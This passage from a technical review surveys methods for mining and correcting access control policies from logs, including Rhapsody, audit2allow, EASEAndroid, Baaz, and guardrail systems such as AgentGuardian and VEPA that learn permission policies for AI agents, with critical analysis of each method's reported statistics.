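A rule that admits all French employees has a confidence of 12/16, or 0.75, compared with 8/12, or 0.67, for a rule that admits all engineers. The French rule scores higher even though no French technician has ever asked for access, because the other French employees' requests raise its average.

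Rhapsody replaces confidence with reliability, which is the lowest confidence of the rule itself or of any narrower version that still covers at least *T* requests:

reliability(rule) = minimum of confidence(rule and extra conditions)

With *T* at 4, the French rule has a reliability of 0, because its narrower version for technicians has a confidence of 0. The engineers' rule has a reliability of 0.5, because its narrower version for US engineers has a confidence of 0.5. The threshold *T* prevents very small groups from determining a rule's reliability. If *T* were 1, a single employee who had never asked for access could reduce an otherwise good rule's reliability to 0.

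Rhapsody first lists every rule that covers at least *T* requests. It then discards rules whose reliability falls below a second threshold, *K*, and rules that cover any request the log shows as denied. Finally, it removes rules that have a shorter equivalent. Cotrini Jimenez proves that the output contains exactly the rules that pass these tests, so the order of the search can't cause the algorithm to miss one. But its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

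The thesis tests Rhapsody on synthetic data, two logs from Amazon and one from a computer lab at ETH Zurich. In the Amazon logs, fewer than 10 per cent of employees had requested any given permission, and in the ETH log fewer than 1 per cent of students had requested access. In most cases, Rhapsody's policies granted over 80 per cent of the permitted requests held back for testing. Xu and Stoller's algorithm granted almost none of them in most cases, and did not finish in time on the ETH data. The contrast with Xu and Stoller's own results is hard to interpret because they measured a log's completeness against what the policy allowed, which is unknown for these real logs, while the thesis measures it against all possible requests.

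Reliability only covers groups that the recorded attributes define. If the company's data did not distinguish technicians from other French staff, the French rule would look sound again.

### Starting from groups of entries

*An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (Karimi, Aldairi and colleagues, 2020) begins with groups of log entries instead of a single seed. It uses the k-modes clustering algorithm to group entries that share many attribute values. Ideally, each cluster corresponds to one rule.

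The method turns a cluster into a rule by comparing it with the whole log. If clerks account for 90 per cent of the entries in a cluster but only 20 per cent of those in the log, and this gap of 70 points exceeds a set threshold, "job is clerk" becomes a condition of the rule. A value that is much rarer in the cluster than in the log becomes an exclusion. The method can therefore express rules with exceptions, such as letting nurses read patients' records except for payment purposes.

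The first set of rules may be too strict in some places and too generous in others. Karimi and colleagues correct it by comparing its decisions with those in the log. They look for patterns in the permitted requests that the rules would deny, and remove the unnecessary conditions that cause the denials. They also look for patterns in the denied requests that the rules would permit, and add the missing conditions.

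Clustering should handle stray entries better than Xu and Stoller's basic algorithm, which has to cover every entry. One odd access barely changes the frequencies in a large cluster. Xu and Stoller also offer a variant that leaves out low-scoring rules and reports as suspected errors the accesses that only those rules covered. An analyst then has to work out whether the permission or an attribute was wrong, or whether the alarm was false. As with mined roles, neither approach catches an excess permission that is used daily.

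The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters. Too few will mix entries from several rules in one cluster, and too many will split one rule into near-duplicates. Karimi and colleagues suggest adding clusters until the fit stops improving much, or trying several numbers and keeping the one that predicts best. They also correct for over-splitting by removing one of two similar rules if doing so does not lower the policy's quality.

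### Testing the rules on later requests

Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, treat a policy as a forecast of what people will need, and test rules mined from one period of a log on the period immediately after it. Their data is 4.7 million events from 38 users of Amazon's cloud at a software company, over 16 months. The company's policy allowed almost everything, so users had little reason to give up on requests or find workarounds. That makes the log a better record of demand than most, though it may also contain accesses that a careful owner would have refused.

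From 30 days of events, the algorithm finds combinations of attribute values that often occur together and treats each as a candidate rule. It scores them as follows:

score = share of remaining log entries covered + ω × (1 − share of all possible requests granted but not logged)

It adds the best candidate to the policy, removes the entries that candidate covers, and repeats until no entries remain. The weight ω has the same role as *w* in Xu and Stoller's formula, but both terms here are shares between 0 and 1, so the effect of changing the weight is easier to predict.

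Sanders and Yue score two kinds of error separately. In slightly simplified form, they are:

under-privilege = later requests that the policy would deny / all later requests

over-privilege = permissions granted but not used later / all permissions not used later

A request made a hundred times counts a hundred times towards under-privilege, so the measure reflects how often the policy would block needed access. Each unused permission counts once towards over-privilege. Keeping the two measures separate lets an owner decide how much of one error to accept to reduce the other.

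Varying the balance between the two errors produced one curve for attribute rules and another for roles. The area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect method, was 0.9973 for attribute rules and 0.9269 for roles. With 30 days of data, attribute rules could grant more of what people later needed than roles based on 120 days. They could also leave fewer unused permissions than roles based on three days.

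This comparison mainly shows that generalising from attributes works better than copying past use. It is weaker evidence against roles than it appears, because the competing algorithm built its policy from the permissions people had exercised in the observation period, without searching for underlying roles as role mining does.

A low rate of over-privilege can also leave a large number of unused permissions. The main data set had 510 million possible combinations of attribute values. At one setting of ω, over-privilege was about 5 per cent, so the policy granted roughly 25 million combinations that nobody used in the test period. Many of these differ only in details such as the place or program from which a user connects, so the number of distinct permissions is smaller. Still, the percentage alone is a poor measure of the damage a stolen account could do.

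Sanders and Yue left out events generated by programs because these were regular enough for simple methods to produce accurate policies. An AI agent that decides for itself how to do a task probably behaves more like the 38 people than like those programs.

### Language models as policy miners

Language models could in principle read a log and propose rules directly. Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, tried this and compared three arrangements while developing a system called LANTERN. In the first two, the model was asked to produce the rules itself, either from the raw log or from a compressed log with repeated patterns removed. In the third, which became LANTERN, the model wrote code to read the organisation's files, an improved version of Xu and Stoller's algorithm mined the rules, and the model then explained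 them in plain English.

| Log entries | Model with raw log | Model with compressed log | Model with mining script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 13 rules, 195 s | 29 rules, 228 s | 5 rules, 1.7 s |
| 1,000 | 18 rules, 243 s | 15 rules, 280 s | 9 rules, 3.4 s |
| 2,000 | 21 rules, 421 s | 18 rules, 450 s | 10 rules, 17.9 s |
| 5,000 | No rules | 11 rules, 531 s | 3 rules, 19.7 s |
| 10,000 | No rules | No rules | 2 rules, 11.9 s |

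With the raw log, the share of logged permissions that the rules covered fell sharply once the log exceeded about 500 entries. Compression delayed the decline until about 700 entries. With the mining script, coverage improved as the log grew and consistently reached 100 per cent. On five larger benchmark logs of 2,000 to 18,000 entries, coverage was between 97 and 100 per cent.

Coverage does not measure excess permissions, so a single rule that permits everything would also score 100 per cent. The script produced ten rules from 2,000 log entries but only two from 10,000. Kumar and colleagues regard fewer rules at full coverage as a sign of a concise policy, but two rules might also cover a large log by permitting far too much. The comparison does not include the number of unlogged permissions the rules granted.

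The plain-English explanations could help managers notice such a rule. Another language model checked the explanations against the formal rules and rated their average accuracy at between 90 and 99.8 per cent, depending on the policy. The lowest figure came from a policy with only three rules, two of which the explanation had wrongly merged. A manager who approved that explanation would have approved a policy different from the one in force.

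More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, gave Gemini and ChatGPT models the easier task of finding the rules behind a complete table of decisions, with a yes or no for every pair of user and resource. The models produced compact, valid policies for small systems. As the numbers of users and resources grew, the models' accuracy and precision declined, and the policies became much longer than necessary. Missing information can't explain these errors, since the table was complete.

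Both studies used models that are now old. LANTERN used Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, so the limit of several hundred entries may not apply to current models. A current agent can also write and run its own mining script, which amounts to the third arrangement. The coverage measure would have the same weakness with any model.

### What a denied request teaches

Most of these algorithms learn mainly from permitted requests, because denied ones are scarce. In the Amazon and ETH logs, the policy had permitted more than 95 per cent of requests. Cotrini Jimenez attributes the denials mostly to human error rather than malice, so they are not a fair sample of what an attacker would try. The methods also disagree about what a denial means:

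| Method | Effect of a denied request |
|---|---|
| Xu and Stoller | None, since the algorithm reads only accesses that took place |
| Rhapsody | Rules out every rule that would permit it |
| Karimi and colleagues | Can add a condition to a rule that would permit it |
| Sanders and Yue | Counts as an attempted use, so a policy that denies it scores worse |

In the last two rows, Karimi and colleagues treat a log entry as a reason to tighten a rule, while Sanders and Yue treat the same entry as a sign that someone needed access. Either can be right, depending on whether the original denial was correct.

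Rhapsody's treatment of denials is the most drastic. In the example with 48 employees, the system first refused the four US engineers who have access, and an administrator then added them as exceptions. Suppose the system also refused a fifth engineer, who never complained. That one denial would eliminate the rule for all engineers, and the mined policy would repeat the wrong block. If the company enforced this policy and later mined the new log, any further refusals of engineers would also count as reasons to reject the rule. Cotrini Jimenez accepts some wrong blocks because people report them, but unless those reports lead to corrections in the data, the algorithm will keep learning from the mistake.

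Some algorithms also learn explicit deny rules. *A Decision Tree Learning Approach for Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies* (2019) identifies an algorithm by Iyer and colleagues as the first to do so. More often, the mined policy has only permit rules and denies whatever they do not match. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) points out that such a policy never abstains. It denies a request unlike anything in the log just as firmly as one that resembles many past denials. An agent's owner could instead have unfamiliar requests trigger an "ask", though this would mean more prompts.

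### Scoring rules when nobody knows the right answers

Researchers who generate a log from a known policy can compare the mined rules with that policy, as Xu and Stoller did. A real log comes without the intended policy, so researchers have to compare the rules with a substitute, and each substitute favours certain errors.

Mined policies are often judged against the log itself. Karimi and colleagues combine a policy's agreement with the logged decisions and its simplicity into a single quality score. A policy that lists every permitted entry scores close to zero because it is so complex, and an empty policy scores zero because it permits nothing. The score rewards a good balance between these extremes, but if the old policy wrongly allowed something, a mined policy earns credit for allowing it too.

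Holding back part of the log for testing doesn't solve this, and it also lets over-permissive rules through. In the example with French employees, the log contains no requests from French technicians, so the held-back part contains none either, and the French rule would pass the test without error. Cotrini Jimenez therefore proposes universal cross-validation, which also lowers a policy's score for each request outside the log that it would permit. This detects the French rule but also penalises correct generalisations. Cotrini Jimenez argues in the thesis that an algorithm should score lower for permitting a group without evidence, even if the owner wants that group to have access.

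Sanders and Yue judge a policy against later use, which measures its inconvenience more directly. Later use is still a record of what people did, which can differ from what the owner wanted. Suppose the company has not yet enforced the rule that lets clerks read invoice folders from their own region, and next month's log contains ten distinct reads, each made once. Nine are within the clerk's own region, and in the tenth a northern clerk opens a southern folder.

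The rule would deny one of the ten reads, so under-privilege is 10 per cent. It would permit three of the 14 possible reads that nobody made, so over-privilege is 21 per cent. The rule may still be exactly what the owner wants, if the three unused permissions are for folders that the clerks will need at the end of the year and the northern clerk was snooping. But if the northern clerk was covering for a sick colleague, the rule would have blocked legitimate work. The scores are the same in both cases, so someone has to ask the owner about those four permissions to find out which one applies.

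## How can records point to single errors in an existing policy?

Most organisations already have a policy and want to correct it without replacing it. Records can point to particular rules or permissions that are probably wrong, so someone who knows the work can check a short list instead of the whole policy. Which errors are listed depends on whether the method uses denials, past accesses, the permissions people hold or the history of how they got them.

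### Turning each denial into a permission

The simplest repair is to allow whatever the policy has just blocked. SELinux has a tool for this, audit2allow, which reads logged denials and writes rules that would have permitted them. Wang (2016), in *Automatic Generation, Refinement and Analysis of Security Policies*, gives an example of a denial from an Android phone. The program `init`, which starts the system's other processes, tried to run a recovery script and failed. SELinux rules refer to labels instead of individual files, so the log entry contains the label of the program, the label of the script, the kind of object and the missing permission. From this entry, audit2allow would write:

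```
allow init system_file:file entrypoint;
```

The `entrypoint` permission lets a file start a process under a given label, in this case the label of `init`. The rule applies to every file labelled `system_file`, which on Android means most of the system folder, and not just to the script. A careful administrator would create a new label for the script and write the rule for that label alone. Wang warns that using the tool blindly may give attackers more opportunities, because existing labels are sometimes too coarse.

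Once the script runs, it makes its own requests. SELinux blocks some of them, and audit2allow turns those denials into more rules, each as broad as the labels involved. No step in this procedure decides that a request should stay blocked, and no step removes a rule. If SELinux blocks requests from malware on the phone, those denials become rules too. Denials stop appearing in the log only when the policy allows everything that any program has attempted so far, harmful or not.

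SELinux has one safeguard, a list of `neverallow` rules that specify accesses no policy may permit. It rejects any new rule that conflicts with the list, but the list covers only the dangers that somebody anticipated.

### Sorting denials before allowing any

Wang, Enck and colleagues (2015), in *EASEAndroid*, tried to separate harmless denials from attacks before proposing rules. They had 1.3 million audit logs from Samsung phones in everyday use during 2014. Their system starts with the existing policy and a small set of access patterns that analysts have already classified, and works roughly as follows:

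1. Reduce each logged event to a pattern consisting of the program, the object, their labels, the kind of object and the permission.
2. Compare each unknown pattern with the known ones. One component looks for the most similar known patterns, another measures the distance to existing rules, and a third looks at which patterns occur together.
3. Combine the results, and classify a pattern as benign or malicious if the evidence is strong enough.
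4. Add the newly classified patterns to the known ones and repeat.
5. Turn the benign patterns into proposed rules and labels.

This is semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled examples to label many more. It imitates an analyst, who would reason that a new action by a known malicious app is probably malicious too, and that a system program doing something close to its usual work is probably harmless.

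The system classified 2,518 new patterns, 336 as benign and 2,182 as malicious. Adding a rule to allow every denied pattern would therefore have permitted more than six malicious patterns for each benign one. The 336 benign patterns yielded 51 rules, which Wang reports were consistent with rules analysts had added by hand. The other 280 of the 331 rules the system proposed presumably forbid malicious patterns.

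Reasoning from similarity fails when an attack looks like ordinary system work. Each round builds on the previous round's classifications, so one such mistake can lead to others. An analyst checking the proposed rules would also have to look at the patterns behind them.

Denials cannot reveal rules that allow too much. To find them, Wang built a second system, SPOKE, which runs a phone maker's functional tests and records the accesses each function makes. In 665 tests of 28 functions, it collected 12,491 access patterns. It then found 320 policy rules that none of these patterns justified and 210 accesses that those rules needlessly permitted. Policy engineers confirmed the findings. However, a rule can also look unjustified because no test covers the function that needs it.

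*SEPAL* (2021) applies a trained model to the rules that phone makers add to Android's policy. It was 15 per cent more accurate on average than EASEAndroid at recognising rules that should not be there, and flagged 7,111 of them.

### Predicting wrong blocks before they happen

Methods based on denials can't find an error until the policy has blocked somebody. *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems* (Bauer, Garriss and Reiter, 2011) describes a way to find wrong blocks before anyone runs into them. In one example, Bob is a new student with a key to a shared office. His supervisor would also let him into the lab and the machine room, but nobody has arranged it. Bob's office mates all use those rooms, so their past accesses suggest that he will need them too.

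The method is called association rule mining. It looks for rules of the form "people who have opened doors A and B have usually opened door C", and judges them by two measures:

support = people who have opened A, B and C / all people

confidence = people who have opened A, B and C / people who have opened A and B

Suppose 20 people use a building. Ten have opened both the shared office and the lab, and eight of those ten have also opened the machine room. The rule "office and lab, therefore machine room" has a support of 8/20, or 0.4, and a confidence of 8/10, or 0.8. The rule predicts that the other two people should also have access to the machine room, so the system would ask whoever controls that room whether to admit them. That person might admit one of them, Bob, but turn away the other, a visitor.

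A rule with a confidence of 1 makes no predictions, since everyone it covers has already opened the door it would predict, but a rule with moderate confidence can make many bad ones. For example, if all 20 people have used the front door and nine have been in a professor's office, the rule "people who use the front door also use the professor's office" has a confidence of 0.45, and the professor would get 11 requests to admit people who merely work in the building. The system therefore keeps a score for each pair of doors, which rises when an owner accepts a prediction and falls when the owner rejects one. It stops using a rule when the total score of the rule's pairs is too low.

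They tested the method on 10,911 attempts by 29 people to open 25 doors with their phones. To find out the intended policy, they gave each person in charge of a door a list of people and asked whom they would be willing to admit. Few studies of access rules measure the intended policy this directly. The answers may slightly overstate how much access was intended, because a person willing to admit someone may not want them to have standing access.

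Bauer and colleagues replayed the log with a minimum confidence of 0.4 and predicted 58 per cent of the access that owners were willing to give and 48 per cent of the access that people went on to use. With higher thresholds, they made more accurate predictions but found fewer gaps.

In the real log, someone changed the policy 212 times while a person waited to get in. The median wait was 98 seconds, but 21 waits lasted more than an hour. In the simulation, acting on the predictions cut the number of such waits by 43 per cent. The total time people spent on the system hardly changed, because owners had more questions to answer. They could usually take their time, since three quarters of the correct predictions came more than a day before the person tried the door.

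The method only adds access, and it can spread excess permissions. The researchers describe someone who enters a room once under exceptional circumstances. The system might then predict that colleagues with similar habits need access to the room too, and an owner who agrees too readily would extend the one-off exception to all of them.

### Correct predictions that find no error

A later study by part of the same team, *Discovering Access-Control Misconfigurations* (Bauer, Liang and colleagues, 2012), points out that earlier tests counted a prediction as a success whenever it matched the intended policy, even if the predicted access was already in force. Suppose a student opens the lab with a credential showing membership of a group that may also enter the machine room. A prediction that the student should have access to the machine room is then correct but useless, since the student can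 already go in. The old scoring method counted such predictions as if they had found access that was wrongly blocked.

Removing these predictions lowers both the accuracy and the number of errors found. If 80 of 100 predictions are right and 50 of those 80 are redundant, removing the redundant ones leaves 50 predictions, of which 30 are right. The accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

The researchers measured the effect on a log of 26,383 accesses by 38 people to 35 resources. At one setting, the results were:

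| Scoring | Accuracy | Share of intended policy found |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant predictions count as successes | 79.1% | 39.5% |
| Redundant predictions removed | 46.1% | 25.8% |
| Redundant predictions removed, and the system learns from all access known to be in force | 59.5% | 37.3% |

When tuned to find as many gaps as possible, the system found 86.8 per cent of them, but 59.6 per cent when redundant predictions were excluded.

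The third row shows that the system can recover part of the loss by using data on which doors a person may open as well as which ones the person has opened, because this gives it more patterns to learn from. Even so, owners would reject about two in five of the predictions they were shown.

Bauer and colleagues also replaced the separate thresholds for support and confidence with a single estimate of how often a rule will be right. A confidence of 0.75 is much stronger evidence when it comes from 300 people out of 400 than from three out of four. The new estimate accounts for this, so an administrator no longer has to find a good pair of thresholds by trial and error.

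### People who differ from their peers

*Baaz* (Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg, 2010) looks for both kinds of error by comparing the permissions people hold with a separate record of who works together, such as mailing lists. Unlike role mining, it leaves the policy unchanged and reports only small deviations.

In their worked example, users A, B, C and D can open the same four folders, and one mailing list consists of A, B and C. The list covers most of the people with access, so the system reports that D may not need access. Two other folders are open to C, D, E, F and G. The closest list contains these five plus H and J, so the system reports that H and J may be missing access. It reports people only if they are a minority of the group, by default less than half.

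The researchers tried this on three sets of permissions, and administrators and owners judged every report:

| Permissions checked | Compared with | Reports | Real errors | Intentional exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential file server | Mailing lists | 19 | 18 | 0 |
| Internal web pages | Mailing lists | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Mailing lists | Organisation chart | 51 | 12 | 5 |

On the file server, ten of the errors gave seven people excess access, covering 1,639 of 105,682 folders. The other eight wrongly blocked access. Most of the errors arose when people changed jobs or joined the organisation. In one case, an administrator applied a new policy only to people who arrived after its announcement, so longer-serving staff kept wider access. In another, someone misspelt a name and gave access to an unrelated employee.

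The results depend heavily on the second record. Most of the errors flagged using the organisation chart were false alarms, because the chart shows only who reports directly to each manager, and people also work together in other ways. The second record can also be wrong. When the researchers checked the mailing lists they had used as the standard for the file server, they found a dozen errors.

Without a second record, the system can compare folders with one another. If five people can open the same seven folders and a sixth can open only five of them, the sixth may need access to the other two. On the file server, this method was right about 7 of the 11 permissions it flagged as excessive and none of the 9 it flagged as missing.

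Das and colleagues also had owners check 276 folders by hand, which took two days and found five errors the system had missed. Two involved a mailing list the system was not allowed to read. In the other three, no list matched the people with access, and the error affected two of the three people involved, so they were not a minority. Like role mining, a system that treats the majority's permissions as correct will miss any excess permission that most of a group shares.

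Naldurg and Bhagwan (2011) developed this approach formally in *Understanding policy intent and misconfigurations from implementations*, including guarantees of consistency and convergence. If administrators keep making the suggested changes, the system will eventually have no new changes to suggest. People's permissions are then consistent with those of their peers, but they could still all be wrong in the same way.

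### Policies that look unusual

*Detecting Anomalous Misconfigurations in AWS Identity and Access Management Policies* (van Ede, Khasuntsev and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to whole policies. The researchers collected 2,480 policies from three companies that use Amazon's cloud. They represented each company's policies as a network that links users and roles to policies, policies to the actions they allow or deny, and actions to resources. An algorithm took random walks through the network and summarised the surroundings of each policy in 128 numbers. A second algorithm learned from these numbers what correct policies look like, and flagged any policy that had few others close to it.

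The paper's main claim is that this method finds 3.7 to 6.4 times as many faults as a rule-based tool, at slightly lower precision (the share of flagged policies that are faulty). The claim is based on only 12, 11 and 6 faulty policies at the three companies. The reported percentages imply that the method found 8, 7 and 3 of them, with 4, 3 and 1 false alarms.

The precision was only slightly lower when averaged over all policies, most of which are correct and easy to recognise. For faulty policies alone, it was between 67 and 75 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the rule-based tool. But the researchers had first removed the rules that gave false alarms. With all the rules in place, the tool's precision was between 8 and 15 per cent.

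The comparison of faults found is also weak. None of the companies had written rules for the tool, so it ran on generic rules from the internet. Its reported success rate at the largest company was 10.3 per cent, but finding one of 12 faults would give 8.3 per cent and finding two would give 16.7 per cent, so the two methods may not have been scored on the same faults.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the test. At the largest company, the test set contained 12 faulty policies and 83 correct ones, so about one in eight was faulty. Among all 842 of the company's policies, one in 70 was faulty. If the method kept flagging 4 out of every 83 correct policies, checking all 842 would produce about 40 false alarms along with the 8 faulty policies it caught.

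The network's errors show that it doesn't account for how critical the resources are. It flagged a policy with 762 read-only actions that was harmless because none of the resources were critical, and it missed policies that allowed only a few actions but on critical resources. The researchers had also judged policies largely by how much they permitted, which is close to what the network measures, so the test may overstate how well the method works.

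Its advantage is that it needs no access log and can check a policy before anyone uses it. Van Ede and colleagues contrast this with P-DIFF, an earlier system that learns the effective policy from access logs and can therefore detect a fault only after someone has used it.

### What the history of grants adds

Unlike a permission table, a change log shows when people got their permissions. Kern's method uses this to see what newcomers receive, and treats that as a guide to what people should hold. It can therefore catch excess permissions that most of a team shares.

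In the earlier example of the accounts team, Ann, Ben and Cara had all kept the right to approve payments, while the newcomer Dan had never received it. Role mining flagged Dan as the exception. If the change log showed that none of the last ten people to join the team had received the right on arrival, Ann, Ben and Cara would be the exceptions instead, because they held a leftover permission. Checking the log this way would fail if each newcomer had received a copy of a colleague's access, since the copy could include the leftover permission.

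Kern's team derived 20 high-confidence rules from the pharmaceutical technology company's change log and found 1,157 role assignments that contradicted them. The company's experts checked only some of these assignments, so the share that were actual errors is unknown.

Experts could reduce the work by judging the 20 rules first. If a rule is wrong, they can drop all its suspicious assignments at once. If it is right, they still have to check each case, since a person may have a good reason to be an exception.

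### What a person has to confirm

All of these methods produce suspicions, and somebody has to decide which ones are errors:

| Method | Records it reads | Finds wrong blocks | Finds excess permissions | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| audit2allow | Denials | Yes, mixed with correct blocks | No | Whether to allow the request, and how broad the rule should be |
| EASEAndroid | Denials and known patterns | Yes | No | Which patterns to start from, and whether the proposed rules are sound |
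| Association rules | Past accesses | Yes, often in advance | No | Whether to admit this person |
| Baaz | Permissions and groups | Yes | Yes | Whether the difference is an error or intended |
| van Ede and colleagues | Policies | In principle | Yes | Whether the resources are important enough for the policy to matter |
| Kern | Change log | Not its aim | Yes | Whether the person still needs the role |

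Wrong blocks tend to be easier to confirm than excess permissions. In the door study, owners typically took 23 seconds to respond to a request, and spent less than six of them deciding. They had to judge one person's access to one room that they controlled. To confirm an excess permission, somebody has to find out why the person holds it, and often only the holder knows. Checking the reports on the file server still took only about an hour, because there were few of them and the owners were nearby. For the internal web pages, whose owners worked elsewhere, it took three days of emails.

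Quick answers can do lasting damage because some of these systems learn from them. In the door study, each accepted prediction raises the score of the rule behind it, so an owner who says yes out of habit keeps a bad rule in use, which then suggests more people. Baaz stops showing a report once an administrator marks it invalid, so if the administrator was wrong, the excess permission stays in place and is no longer reported. Administrators could guard against this by having a second person recheck a random sample of the dismissed reports.

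## Can an agent's policy be learned and corrected from its own logs?

Researchers have turned agents' logs into policies that make most decisions correctly in tests. But the logs don't contain the owner's intentions, so every method needs another source for them, such as a supervised trial, labelled feedback or the user's earlier answers. Unlike administrators who mine rules from employees' access logs, an agent's owner can run the agent sixty times before anyone relies on it, or repeat a task with one action removed.

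### Learning a policy from a trial period

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, describe a system that records an agent's behaviour during a supervised trial and afterwards blocks departures from it. It works as follows:

1. Users give the agent only legitimate tasks, while a monitoring tool records each tool call, its inputs and the model's reasoning.
2. The system builds a graph of permitted tool sequences. It links one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one trial run.
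3. For each tool, it converts every recorded call into 150 numbers that represent the input, the reasoning, the result and measurements such as duration and time of day. It then clusters similar calls.
4. It turns each cluster into a rule. The measurements become ranges, and the text inputs become patterns that match the examples. A language model merges overlapping patterns.
5. After the trial, a call goes ahead only if the sequence so far follows the graph and the call fits one of the rules.

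One of the resulting rules covers an agent's file-reading tool. It allows calls between 07:33 and 20:25, and only for paths that match the pattern below, in which "…" stands for any characters except spaces:

```
./( Cars/… | AI/ai-…-2025 | … ).txt
```

This rule allows nearly every text file under the working folder, because its third option matches any path without spaces. Abaev and colleagues describe it as limiting the agent to text files in two folders, with a naming condition in one of them, so they appear to have missed the mistake. An owner can catch such a mistake by reading the policy, which is an advantage of written patterns over a classifier.

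The system was tested on two applications, one that researches a topic and emails a summary, and one that diagnoses computer faults. Each had 60 trial runs, followed by a test with 40 new legitimate tasks and 10 bad ones.

| Application | Wrong blocks | Wrong allows | Legitimate tasks on which the agent itself went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge assistant | 5 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 40 |
| IT support | 3 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 40 |
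| **Total** | **8 of 80 (10%)** | **2 of 20 (10%)** | **6 of 80 (7.5%)** |

The last column lists cases where the agent's model invented a file name or proposed an irrelevant tool. The system flagged these too, but Abaev and colleagues count them separately because the agent made the error. A user would have had trouble with 14 of the 80 legitimate tasks.

Two misses in 20 bad cases give only a rough estimate of the true rate of wrong allows. The 95 per cent interval is about 1 to 32 per cent, compared with 4 to 19 per cent for wrong blocks. The bad cases were also not sampled from what an agent would meet in use. Some were merely malformed, such as an email address without an @ sign, and are easy to catch with a pattern.

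Half of the wrong blocks came from unusually long inputs or slow processing, and the other half from legitimate tool sequences that had not occurred in the trial. By the rule of three, a sequence that never occurs in 60 runs may still be needed in up to 5 per cent of tasks, so a trial of this length will miss some legitimate sequences.

A shorter trial made the policy looser. With only 10 runs, the text patterns were so general that they matched almost any input, probably because ten varied examples had too little in common to support a narrower pattern. An owner who cuts the trial short will therefore get a policy that looks complete but hardly restricts what the agent can pass to its tools. The numerical ranges, by contrast, can only widen with each additional run.

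The method also assumes that everything in the trial is legitimate, so the resulting policy permits anything the agent does habitually. Abaev and colleagues found that a weak model makes this worse, because its errors enter the recorded runs and lead to poorer policies. When they switched the agents to the smaller GPT-4o mini, the number of legitimate tasks on which the agent went wrong rose from 6 to 37.

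### Revising rules from feedback

A policy from a trial period becomes outdated as the agent's work changes. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, describe a system that keeps revising its rules while the agent is in use. A language model first converts each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the sensitivity of the data and the recipient's affiliation. Rules then test those fields:

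```
refuse if data is confidential and recipient is external
```

After each batch of actions, the system receives feedback on some of its decisions and updates the policy:

1. A language model proposes edits that would correct recent mistakes. It can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
2. A checker, which is an ordinary program, rejects any proposal with malformed or conflicting rules. Two rules conflict if some possible record would match both and they give opposite decisions.
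3. The system scores each remaining candidate on how well it corrects past mistakes and how well it preserves decisions that were already right. It chooses the candidate whose lower score is highest.
4. A rule takes effect only when enough feedback supports it. Until then, the system stores the rule but doesn't use it for decisions.

If no active rule covers an action, a language model can decide instead.

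The fourth step matters because a rule can pass the checker and still be wrong. Let *s* be the number of labelled cases that a rule decides correctly and *c* the number it decides wrongly. If every error rate was equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), the rule's true error rate *q* has this distribution:

q ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)

The rule takes effect if an upper bound on *q* is no higher than a limit the owner has chosen. With no contrary cases, the probability that *q* exceeds some value *x* is (1 − x)ˢ⁺¹. Suppose the owner wants to be 95 per cent sure that a rule is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time:

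0.9ˢ⁺¹ ≤ 0.05

s + 1 ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

Since *s* is a whole number, the rule needs 28 consistent cases if there are no contrary ones, 44 if there is one, and 58 if there are two.

Collecting that much evidence can take months. If an agent performs 100 actions a day, a rule applies to one action in 200, and half of all actions receive feedback, the rule gets one labelled case every four days and takes 112 days to reach 28 cases.

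Nguyen and colleagues used a more lenient test so that rules would take effect sooner. They compared their 5 per cent limit with the median of the distribution instead of a 95 per cent bound, so 13 consistent cases were enough. After 13 such cases, the 95 per cent bound is still about 19 per cent.

The count also tends to overstate the support for new rules, because the language model writes a rule to fit certain cases and those same cases then count as evidence for it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a stricter system could count only feedback that arrives after the rule was written, though rules would then take effect more slowly.

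### How well the revised rules performed

The researchers tested VEPA on three benchmarks of agent actions labelled safe or unsafe. They compared it with LiSA and AGrail, which store ordinary-language lessons from feedback and use a language model to apply them. The scores below are for a mixture of all three benchmarks. F1 reflects both missed and mistaken decisions. It is averaged over "allow" and "refuse", and a perfect score is 1.

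| Feedback | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of actions labelled | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Half labelled, 10% of labels flipped at random | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 5% of actions labelled | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| False labels concentrated on one kind of attack | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

VEPA led in every condition, although on one individual benchmark it beat the best alternative by only 0.02. The main comparisons include only actions that VEPA's active rules covered, which was 80 to 89 per cent of actions by the final round, depending on the benchmark. VEPA also reversed fewer previously correct decisions (3.8 per cent, against 8.5 for LiSA).

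An F1 of 0.86 on a roughly even mix of safe and unsafe actions corresponds to about 14 wrong decisions in 100, almost three times the 5 per cent limit for each rule. Early rounds account for some of these errors. But we would also expect a gap like this if the evidence for new rules made them look better than they were.

Nguyen and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time and scored the rules on all actions, counting undecided ones as errors. F1 fell by 0.13 without the checker, by 0.04 when the search kept only its newest candidate, and by 0.03 without the evidence requirement. Dropping the evidence requirement puts more rules into effect, which should leave fewer actions undecided, so the extra rules must have made enough wrong decisions to outweigh that gain.

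### When the feedback leans towards yes

All of VEPA's feedback came from benchmark labels, and in the test with flipped labels, "safe" and "unsafe" labels were equally likely to be wrong. In real use, much of the feedback would presumably come from users' approval decisions, where most mistakes are approvals of unsafe actions.

Random label errors make the evidence requirement harder to meet. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped, a perfect rule appears to be wrong 10 per cent of the time, so under a 5 per cent error limit it will stop applying as evidence accumulates. The policy then decides fewer actions, and an F1 score based only on the actions it decides doesn't reflect this loss.

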